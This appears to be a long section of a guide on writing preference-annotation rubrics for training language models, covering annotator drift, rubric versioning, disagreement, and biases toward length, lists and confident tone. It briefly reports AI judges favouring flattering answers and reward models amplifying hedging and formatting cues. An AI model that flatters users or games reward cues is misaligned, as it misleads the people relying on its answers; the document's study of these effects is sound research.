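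The study argues that its participants might not have settled on criteria even with more time, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see. A study of nine people doing one small task isn't enough to establish this. The participants could also rewrite their own criteria, which annotators usually can't, so the result applies more directly to people who write rubrics than to annotators.

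A much larger body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on these pairs rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, according to *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. At that rate, an unchanged model would seem much worse within a year.

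When voters chose between two answers in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. This suggests that comparisons stay more stable over time than judgements of whether a response is good enough. Hiring new annotators may not restore the earlier standard, since first-time voters were 11.6 points more critical than first-time voters a year earlier. These voters had no rubric, though, and level descriptions with worked examples should slow this drift in standards.

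*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits against drift. An audit can show annotators some old items again without telling them. Some answers will change even without drift, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that the typical annotator is inconsistent even across similar prompts. The developer therefore needs a baseline, such as the share of answers that change after a week. If that share is 15% after a week and 16% after three months, the annotators' standard has probably stayed the same. If it is 30% after three months, or if most of the changes favour shorter responses, the standard has probably changed.

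Suppose 40 annotators each judge 100 pairs a week, including five check items. If the team gets 80% of its 200 check items right, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so a large drop would show up within a week. A single annotator sees only 20 check items in four weeks, which gives a margin of about 17.5 points. The check items should vary, because annotators may recognise repeated ones.

### Version numbers and old labels

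Rubric writers have to update the rubric in an orderly way as questions come in. According to Tom's Hardware, one Project Lily annotator said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Mercor warns against leaving clarifications in a chat channel, where newcomers struggle to find them. It suggests logging each question and its answer in a shared spreadsheet, then updating the instructions.

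Mercor also recommends major and minor version numbers, such as 2.0 and 2.1, and storing the version with every label. A sensible convention is to use a minor number for changes that only clarify the intended answers, and a major number for changes that alter some of them. Each version also needs a note, such as:

> Version 2.0 adds a rule that if a student will be graded on the work, annotators should prefer a response that helps the student write it over one that supplies a finished text. Earlier versions had no rule for this case. The change affects requests for essays, reports and problem sets, and worked examples 4 and 11 need rechecking.

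Without version numbers, a developer may train on labels that follow an abandoned rule, or penalise annotators for following a rule that was correct at the time. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes a change that warranted a major version number. Until December 2024, contractors rating responses from Google's Gemini model could skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. Google then reportedly told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note instead of skipping. Google said the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. Still, anyone who pooled ratings from before and after the change would be combining specialist answers rated by people with different levels of expertise.

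Old labels can usually stay after a minor change to the rubric. After a major change, the author should find the old items that the new rule affects and have two groups of annotators relabel the same 100 of them, one group using the old version and the other using the new one. If 15% of labels change under the old version and 40% under the new one, the rule accounts for about 25 percentage points of the change, give or take 12, and the old labels on such items need replacing. If the two rates are similar, the new rule has made little practical difference.

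A new rule may affect only a small share of comparisons, so replacing the outdated labels often takes less time than relabelling the whole set. At four minutes each, relabelling 20,000 comparisons would take 1,333 hours, but relabelling the 5% that the essay rule might affect would take 67. A developer who can't spare that time can leave the affected comparisons out of training, as long as enough new ones cover the same kind of request.

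## Disagreement that a rubric cannot remove

In the homework pilot, the author attributed three of the 18 disagreements to real differences of view, including one over a joke in an explanation of fractions. A rule against jokes would make annotators agree about that pair, but some students would still learn more from the version with the joke, and the labels would no longer reflect that.

Better wording settles a disagreement when annotators misread the rubric or its author forgot to cover a case. But annotators still won't know who the user is, and people with different values or tastes may still want different responses. An author can write a rule for such cases, and annotators will probably follow it, but the rule will override some people's judgments or preferences.

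### Six kinds of lasting disagreement

| Why annotators disagree | Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several valid readings | Pretend you are a PostgreSQL server | Describes itself as robust and scalable | Shows a database command line and asks what to do next |
| The right length depends on the reader | Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift? | 356 words on style and other factors | 53 words saying that it depends on the person |
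| Some people want a refusal | What are acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet? | Says that physical discipline isn't acceptable | Lists some ways |
| Taste | Write a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | Opens with a "mumbling pot" | Opens with a "kitchen-bramble" |
| Annotators lack the expertise | Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril, my blood pressure drug? | "Yes, that's fine." | "Ask your doctor first, because the two can interact." |
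| Annotators have no settled view | Hello | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | "Hello! What can I do for you?" |

The first four examples come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The ibuprofen example is hypothetical, and the greeting example adapts one from *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026).

A rubric could define "pretend you are" as a request for role-play, which would settle the PostgreSQL prompt and others like it. But it can't resolve every ambiguous prompt. Someone who asks "What is a transformer?" may want to know about electrical equipment or about language models, and the annotator can't find out which. The necklace question has only one meaning, but a user looking for ideas needs the long answer, while one standing in a shop needs the short one.

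Annotators can understand the pet question and still disagree about whether a model should answer it. Both recipes do what the user asked, so an annotator's choice depends on which nonsense words they enjoy more.

Response 2 gives the right answer to the ibuprofen question, because ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect and the combination can harm the kidneys. Annotators who don't know this may prefer the more direct answer, and asking ten of them instead of three won't help if most make the same mistake. The responses to the greeting are about equally good, so an annotator who has to choose may as well pick at random.

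### How common the causes are

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets for which they had every annotator's individual judgement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged four times. Its annotators could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores to preferences, treating a one-point difference between two scores as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They used about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, including those NVIDIA had removed because annotators disagreed too much.

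In 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, with a match counted only when two researchers chose exactly the same set of causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

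| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Several valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors that are hard to spot or weigh | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
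| Refusals because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |

With samples this small, the larger percentages could be off by 10 to 14 points. The percentages also depend on the mix of prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why its annotators disagreed so much more about refusals.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. The number of diverging pairs can't establish this. If every pair had a right answer and each of four annotators independently missed it 15% of the time, 48% of pairs would have at least one dissenter. The conclusion therefore depends on how the researchers read the examples, and they could take an annotator's mistake for a preference. If annotators disagree about a long response and a short one, length looks like the cause, even if they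 disagreed because one of them overlooked an error.

The table also doesn't show how many of these disagreements a better rubric would settle. Length is the most common cause in both datasets, and NVIDIA's later rule to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses could settle some of those cases. It wouldn't help with the necklace question, because the longer response there contains more advice.

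Disagreement also varies by subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, compared each pair. The experts first practised on 20 pairs and had to match the researchers' answers on at least 80% of them. Their instructions ranked the priorities to apply when one report was better in some respects and worse in others.

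| Topic | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement, if chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.50 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.37 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.35 | 67% |
| All topics | 0.43 | 71% |

Experts agreed more about law than about the arts, as one would expect if taste matters more in the arts. But the gap was only about eight percentage points, and two experts with the same instructions still disagreed on a quarter of the legal pairs. This was partly because the researchers had filtered out weak reports and kept the best two for each question, so many of the choices were close.

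Lv and colleagues treat the 71% agreement between two experts as a practical upper limit on how often a model could predict these labels. That would be correct if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. If every pair split experts about 83% to 17%, two experts would also agree 71% of the time, but a model that always picked the more popular report would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time. The true limit could be anywhere from 71% to 92%, so a model that reaches 71% may still have room to improve.

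### Sorting the causes

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and sort its causes by where they arise:

- *Data factors* are properties of the text, such as ambiguity or missing context.
- *Task factors* include the instructions, the rating scale, the interface, the order of items, and fatigue.
- *Annotator factors* include values, personality, group identity and plain inconsistency.

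A rubric writer controls many of the task factors directly, but can change the other factors only by editing the prompts or recruiting different people. The factors also interact. For example, people disagree about which of the two answers to the necklace question is more helpful, though they would all agree on which is shorter.

Xu and Jurgens also separate systematic variation, such as one annotator's constant dislike of bulleted lists, from random variation, such as an occasional misreading. A model can learn to predict the dislike but not the misreadings.

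### How reward models treat divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 other pairs. One of the HelpSteer2 models predicted a single score for each response. On average, the two scores in a pair differed by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 points when annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 points when most annotators called a tie.

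The reward model therefore scored one response above the other by almost as wide a margin when people were split as when they agreed. A language model trained on these scores would learn to give everyone the response that one side prefers.

Training on every individual label instead of only the majority verdict didn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between the scores of two responses could identify pairs that strongly divided annotators. They measured the probability that a model would rank a random divided pair as more divisive than a random pair with high agreement. Models that give each response a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 that guessing would give.

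A single score can't show whether people are divided. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference for one response over another means a gap of 0.41 between their scores. The gap is the same whether everyone finds the responses nearly equal or 60% of people love the first and 40% love the second.

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response. The best of these reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Models that predicted a mean and a spread picked annotators' preferred response as often as ordinary reward models did. At 0.65, the model still ranks about a third of such comparisons wrongly. That may be good enough for choosing which pairs to send to more annotators, but not for deleting pairs automatically.

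### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether some annotations express a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions that they had no opinion about, or gave very different answers when asked again months later. They divide annotations into four types:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference and is only completing the task.
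- A *constructed preference* is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant at that moment, so it may change the next time.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the process, such as confusing instructions or careless reading.
- A *genuine preference* reflects what the annotator actually values, although it may still be weak.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in two datasets in which the same person had rated similar items on a scale of about 100 points. In one of them, PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies. In 20% of the 683 pairs of very similar items, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. The researchers then classified by hand the 44 cases in which the ratings differed that much even though the prompt, reply and model were identical.

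| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | One person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | One person rated a reply that only repeated the prompt 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | One person rated a reply that agreed with a political statement 63 and 85 |

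These percentages cover only ratings that had already changed a lot, so they don't mean that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes. The researchers also had to judge for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a given exchange.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, asks people how harmful a prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the same annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

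More consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain some of the link between consistency and higher ratings, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model.

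The results are a poor guide to everyday helpfulness because they concern values and harm more than requests for recipes or tax advice. Ratings out of 100 can also drift more easily than choices between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The results are most relevant to a helpfulness rubric when the responses are nearly identical or the topic is controversial.

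### Telling the kinds apart

The most direct test is to show the same pair to the same annotators again. Suppose two annotators disagree about 40 pairs and judge them again a few weeks later, with the responses in the opposite order so that they are less likely to remember. The results depend on why they disagreed:

| Why they disagreed | Individual choices that change | Pairs on which they now agree |
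|---|---|---|
| Both have settled views | 0% | 0% |
| Both guessed | 50% | 50% |
| One slipped, and each slips 15% of the time | 50% | about 75% |

In the last row, the annotator who slipped usually corrects the mistake, and the other annotator occasionally makes a new one. With forty pairs, the percentages in the last column have a margin of error of up to 15 points, which is precise enough to recognise settled views easily and often to tell guesses from slips. A real set of disagreements will be a mixture of all three, so its percentages will fall somewhere in between.

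*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this kind of test on annotators who rated how similar two responses were. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, though two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form, so people can evidently be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. However, Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time.

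Repeating a question can't reveal that annotators understand it differently, because each of them could give the same answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another, and practical to a third. Asking for reasons exposes the difference, and the rubric's author can then specify which meaning applies. Lv and colleagues required a one- to three-sentence explanation for every choice.

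Telling annotators more about the user shows whether they disagreed because they had imagined different users. If most of them choose the short necklace answer after learning that the user is in a shop, that was the cause. If they still split, the cause is more likely to be taste, carelessness or something else in the responses.

Tracking disagreement over time can also help identify its cause. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels for political text in Setswana, a southern African language. In every batch, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, which the paper attributes to the indirect way people express criticism in Setswana. In later batches, annotators confused all the labels more often, which the paper attributes to the annotation process, including annotators who had started to label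 mechanically. A rubric author could make the same comparison by tracking disagreements about length, accuracy and tone separately across batches.

### Letting annotators say they cannot tell

An annotator who lacks expertise or has no preference needs a way to say so. In December 2024, Google largely removed this option for the contractors who rated Gemini's answers. It told them to rate the parts of specialist prompts they understood and add a note. According to Engadget, they could now skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified.

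Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that it uses their ratings in aggregate as one measure of how well its systems work. It added that the change needn't affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were only supposed to rate the parts they understood.

This is reasonable if the form asks about each quality separately. A historian can judge whether the ibuprofen answer is well organised and mark its accuracy as "cannot tell". If the form asks only which response is better, the historian's opinion of the style also counts as a judgment of the medical content. A note about missing expertise helps only if someone reads it before using the label.

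Skipping specialist prompts leaves the reward model with few labels for them. Lv and colleagues let experts flag a pair as outside their expertise, then gave it to someone else. This keeps the prompt in the dataset, but the developer has to recruit and pay enough experts.

For pairs like the two greetings, annotators need an option for "no real difference". Lv and colleagues decided against one after their pilot, because annotators mostly used it on borderline pairs, and those became the noisiest part of the data. They used the majority of three forced choices instead. But 42% of their pairs split two to one, and a label that records only the winner doesn't distinguish these from unanimous ones.

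### Supplying the missing user

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used three AI models to examine 3,580 prompts from common tests of language models, and the models agreed that 1,881 (53%) needed more context. The researchers added follow-up questions with possible answers to those prompts. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has hypertension.

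Three people then judged each pair of responses, with or without this context. Context raised agreement between people by about three to five percentage points, and between AI judges by three to ten. It also made judges less likely to cite style as the reason for their choices, and it sometimes changed which of two models ranked higher.

Knowing the user may not explain all of the improvement in agreement. Annotators who saw the context also had to check each response against each of the user's stated needs before choosing, while the others went straight to an overall choice. The checklist could have raised agreement by itself. Even with both the context and the checklist, agreement rose only slightly, so most of the disagreement must have had other causes.

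Context gives annotators more to read. Malaviya and colleagues used about nine questions and answers per prompt, but one or two facts would often be enough. The label is also valid only for the user described in the context. If annotators know that a user asking about coffee has hypertension, but the reward model is given only the original question, it will learn to prefer a warning about blood pressure for everyone who asks about coffee. The developer therefore has to include the context in the training data. If the context is invented, the developer also needs a variety of users, or the model will learn to serve the one the writer imagined.

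### Recording the spread of views

When a disagreement reflects taste or values, a developer can keep all the votes instead of reducing them to one verdict. But measuring how opinion is split takes many annotators, which a developer can usually afford only for a sample of prompts. If 60% of people prefer one response, three randomly chosen annotators will still all agree 28% of the time. Even with ten annotators, the measured share could be off by about 30 percentage points.

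Choosing one annotator from each demographic group doesn't guarantee a good range of views. Xu and Jurgens report that group identity often helps explain judgements about toxic language, but doesn't consistently help explain judgements in tasks such as rating how similar two words are.

Recording the spread also postpones the decision about how the model should respond when a user asks about disciplining a pet. The model could tailor its answer using information about the user, ask a question, or present several views, but someone still has to choose among these approaches.

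### Settling the matter by policy

A developer can decide that its model should refuse to suggest ways of hitting a pet, and tell annotators to prefer the refusal. This approach, called prescriptive annotation, makes the model's behaviour predictable, but users who wanted an answer lose out. Annotators then agree more often, but this doesn't show that those users have changed their minds.

A strict rule can also produce labels that hardly anyone would accept. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by violence. The researchers aimed for agreement among annotators and got it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of amateur clips, in the same violence category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

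Kraus and Kroll recommend relying on people's intuitions for concepts that nobody can define exhaustively. That suits a developer who wants to learn what the public thinks, but is little help to one who needs a consistent policy on refusals. The television example supports checking a rule's results more than it supports having no rule.

The developer also has to make its evaluations consistent with its policy. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores responses. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. On six others, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred another response in five of the six. If a developer's policy is to refuse or ask for clarification in such cases, its model would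 score lower for following the policy.

Annotators can apply a policy without hiding their own views if the form asks both which response follows the policy and which one they would rather receive. The developer trains the model on the answers to the first question. If 45% of annotators would rather receive the response that the policy rejects, the developer knows how unpopular the rule is and can reconsider it. The second question adds only a few seconds to a comparison, and the developer could ask it for just a random tenth of comparisons.

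## Checking that agreement tracks helpfulness

A rule that reduces disagreement between annotators can also make their labels worse. Suppose a rubric's author replaces "Choose the more helpful response" with "Choose the longer response". Under the old instruction, each annotator independently picks the response that users find more helpful 85% of the time. Under the new one, annotators correctly identify the longer response 99% of the time, but the longer response is more helpful in only 60% of pairs.

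| | "More helpful" | "Longer" |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 75% | 98% |
| One annotator's label is right | 85% | 60% |
| The majority of three is right | 94% | 60% |

The new rule makes the labels more consistent but less valid. Hiring more annotators corrects many of the errors made under the old rule, but it doesn't correct any of the errors the new rule causes.

### Six guidelines for the same task

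Real guidelines can come close to the length rule. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia et al., 2023) tested whether research groups that tailor their guidelines for high agreement end up labelling the same text differently. Six pairs of researchers started from one-sentence definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, then rated chatbots' replies to short conversations from 1 to 5 on each.

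The pairs followed a procedure called LEAP. Both partners rated 50 replies independently, then discussed their differences in a recorded 30-minute session. Groups 1 and 2 rated the same replies again, in a new order, until their average kappa passed 0.7, then moved on to new ones. Groups 3 to 6 got new replies every time, and none reached 0.7. Finally, each researcher rated 400 replies, and each pair wrote up its guidelines. Annotators on Mechanical Turk then applied the guidelines to the same 400 replies.

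The table shows average weighted kappas between these annotators.

| | Appropriateness | Information | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2, same guidelines | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Groups 1 and 2, different guidelines | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Groups 3 to 6, same guidelines | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Groups 3 to 6, different guidelines | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The hypothesis mostly held. Annotators with different guidelines agreed less, especially about humanlikeness. The gap was smaller for appropriateness, probably because every group asked whether the reply made sense after the conversation. But the study doesn't clearly show that tailoring caused the groups to diverge. Among Groups 3 to 6, researchers from different groups mostly agreed poorly throughout, so they may have started with different ideas and never converged.

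The low kappas within groups also show that annotators who pass screening may still disagree with each other. Ten annotators tried out for each of the first two groups, and Lee and colleagues kept only the three or four whose average kappa with the researchers passed 0.7. Those who worked from Group 1's guidelines then had a kappa of 0.09 with each other on information content.

Group 2 rated information content by counting sentences. A reply needed at least three for a 4 and at least four for a 5. Group 1 rated how specific the reply was, and gave "I really miss them, now that they're gone" as an example of a 5. That reply could get at most a 3 under Group 2's guidelines.

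Group 4's annotators had the highest average agreement, but their guidelines did not clearly separate humanlikeness from appropriateness. A sensible reply unrelated to the conversation got a 1 for humanlikeness, although a person could easily have written it. One version of the chatbot BlenderBot 2 averaged 2.42 for humanlikeness under Group 4's guidelines and 4.79 under Group 6's, which left the conversation out of the humanlikeness rating. For eight of the ten sources of replies, Group 4's average ratings for appropriateness and humanlikeness were within 0.11 of each other. Anyone who chose guidelines by agreement alone would have picked Group 4's, even though both ratings measured relevance.

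### Cues that annotators mistake for quality

Annotators may favour long responses even if the rubric doesn't mention length. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, people preferred longer responses most often in Hindi, choosing the longer one as more relevant 85.6% of the time. But *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses in one dataset averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The two responses in most pairs were nearly equal in length, so annotators had little opportunity to favour the longer one. Longer responses can also be better, so neither figure measures bias by itself.

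Formatting also influences annotators' choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response had a structure such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

A confident tone is more dangerous because it hides errors. Hosking and colleagues told language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and did not tell annotators about these instructions. They then excluded refusals and compared how often annotators and experts marked responses as factually wrong.

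| Tone | Annotators | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative responses had the most errors according to the experts and the fewest according to the annotators. The experts were the researchers themselves, and each of their percentages appears to be based on about 50 to 60 responses, so it could be off by around ten points. The gap between experts and annotators on authoritative responses is much larger than that.

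The rubric had a criterion for factual errors and told annotators to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so better wording might not have helped much. The problem may have been that annotators spent too little time on each pair. They earned £0.60 per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error.

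The evidence on flattery is less clear. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to opinionated questions so that they agreed effusively with the user. Human judges chose the flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. But the human judges hadn't written the questions, so the flattery wasn't aimed at them. Users may be more likely to prefer a response that praises their own opinions.

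### How a flaw reaches the trained model

Suppose a rubric says "Prefer the better organised response" without defining "organised", and annotators take lists as a sign of organisation. The flaw then spreads in stages:

1. *Labels:* when two responses are equally good and only one has a list, annotators choose it 65.5% of the time, the rate in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data.
2. *Reward model:* the record contains the winner but not the reason, so training gives lists a bonus of $\ln(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$ points. The version with a list now gets the higher score in *every* otherwise identical pair, not just in 65.5% of them.
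3. *Language model:* reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{0.64/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the original model used lists in 20% of its answers and $\beta$ is 0.2, the new one uses them in 86%.
4. *Evaluation:* annotators compare the two models using the same rubric. They prefer the new model's answers 60% of the time, even if the content is no better.

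The third step assumes that training reaches its theoretical optimum. The 65.5% figure is also probably too high for equally good responses, since some of the responses with lists must have been better in other ways.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for this kind of amplification using pairs that differed mainly in one feature. The models they tested preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it almost as often, so structure isn't a clear case. The evidence is clearer for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models' preferences differed from the majority of people's more than half the time.

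OpenAI's researchers suspected that one of their instructions had affected InstructGPT in this way. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. The researchers had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty. They thought annotators had therefore rewarded hedging, and the reward model had learned to reward it too.

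Once developers know about such a bias, they can partly correct it without new annotators. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing response was a biased version of the rejected one. This reduced the average rate at which reward models contradicted people from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it overcorrected for structure, where the rate rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

### Predicting the choices of unseen annotators

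The instruction about humility would have passed one of OpenAI's main checks on its annotators' labels. In the five-group test described earlier, InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of annotators they weren't trained on with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training data.

This result is good but limited. Two annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted the choices of an annotator they hadn't been trained on almost as well as another annotator would have. The models had evidently learned mostly what annotators had in common rather than one person's quirks. A developer could therefore replace some annotators without changing the reward model much.

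But the test can't show that the annotators' shared preference was for helpfulness. If their shared instructions had made them favor hedging, that would also have helped the models predict unseen annotators' choices. The rubric "Choose the longer response" would be worse, but it would do better on this test, because a reward model could predict nearly 99% of the annotators' choices.

### Checks on validity

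Testing a rubric's validity requires evidence of helpfulness from outside the rubric. The rubric's author can create pairs with a known winner by damaging good responses, such as by removing a necessary step or changing a correct figure. If the rubric is valid, annotators who follow it should prefer the original to the damaged version.

The damage to the worse response has to be subtle. In Hosking and colleagues' study, annotators rated mismatched responses below genuine ones more than 97% of the time but missed most of the factual errors in confident responses. The better response also shouldn't always be the longer one, which it nearly always was in Yang and colleagues' legal experiment.

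To find out how much annotators rely on length, the author can measure agreement separately on pairs of responses with nearly equal length. If annotators followed the length rule, agreement would fall from 98% towards 50%. A small fall is normal, because responses of similar length may also be closer in quality.

Pairs in which the shorter response is better are a harder test. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on Chatbot Arena votes in which people clearly preferred one response although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A model that always chose the shorter response would get a perfect score on these pairs, so an author who borrows the idea should add an equal number of pairs in which the longer response is better.

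Rewriting gives more control over what differs between the paired responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model add a feature such as jargon to a response, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other rather than with the original, so that side effects of rewriting would largely cancel out. The model can still make unintended changes to the content, so someone should read the pairs before annotators see them.

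Outside experts can spot errors that other annotators miss, but asking them only which response is better wastes much of their knowledge. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons between language models' answers to medical questions. They also rated answers from −2 to 2 for harmlessness and accuracy, with negative ratings for misleading or unsafe content. The model they preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, got negative ratings for harmlessness 18.0% of the time, while the third most preferred, DeepSeek-Chat, got them 5.0% of the time. (The models didn't all answer the same questions, so this isn't a fair safety ranking.)

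Differences in length, clarity and completeness explained the clinicians' choices slightly better than differences in accuracy and harmlessness did. Clarity and completeness are part of helpfulness, so this doesn't prove that the clinicians chose badly. But a developer who wants to know whether a rubric rewards accurate answers should have experts rate accuracy separately.

The original users know what they wanted, which makes their verdicts valuable. But *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote on chatbots' answers, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully. They may also favour answers that are long, confident or full of emojis, or that arrive faster. Asking users later whether the code ran or the recipe worked would avoid some of these problems, though few may reply.

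A second group of annotators can use the same written rubric without access to the first group's training sessions or chat channel. If the two groups' labels differ, the first group probably relied on rules that nobody wrote down. Matching labels mean the rubric is clear, but it may still be wrong. To check for errors, the author can give another team only the standard that the rubric is meant to apply and ask them to write their own rubric. Where the two rubrics lead to different labels, the teams can discuss which label fits the standard better.

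The most direct way to compare two versions of a rubric is to train a small reward model on labels from each. Each model picks the best of, say, 16 responses to every new prompt, and people who have seen neither rubric compare the picks. The rubric's author can also check whether one model picks longer responses or more lists. The human comparison is expensive because reliably detecting a 55% win rate takes about 800 judgments. A small model may not predict how a large one will behave, and the people comparing the picks may share the annotators' bias toward long or confident responses.

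An author with a small budget should probably start with the damaged responses and make the damaged version the longer one in half the pairs. At four minutes each, 100 pairs take one annotator less than seven hours.

### Annotators who let AI choose

Many of these checks assume that annotators make their own judgements. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several people hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One annotator told Cox this happened "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how common the practice is.

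Annotators who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree regardless of the rubric. Suppose two annotators agree 95% of the time if both use the chatbot and 75% of the time otherwise. If 30% of annotators use it, overall agreement rises only from 75% to 77%, which is easy to miss. If 60% use it, agreement reaches 82%, and an author who had just revised the rubric might attribute the increase to the revision.

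The chatbot's biases would also affect the labels. *PRIMEAPE* found that when people called a tie and an AI judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. AI judges also favoured whichever response came first.

According to Cox, an internal document tells reviewers of annotators' work not to use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable. Reviewers should instead judge the overall pattern, and shouldn't tell annotators what made them suspicious. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Most of these signs appear only in written explanations, so an annotator who copies only a chatbot's choice is harder to catch.

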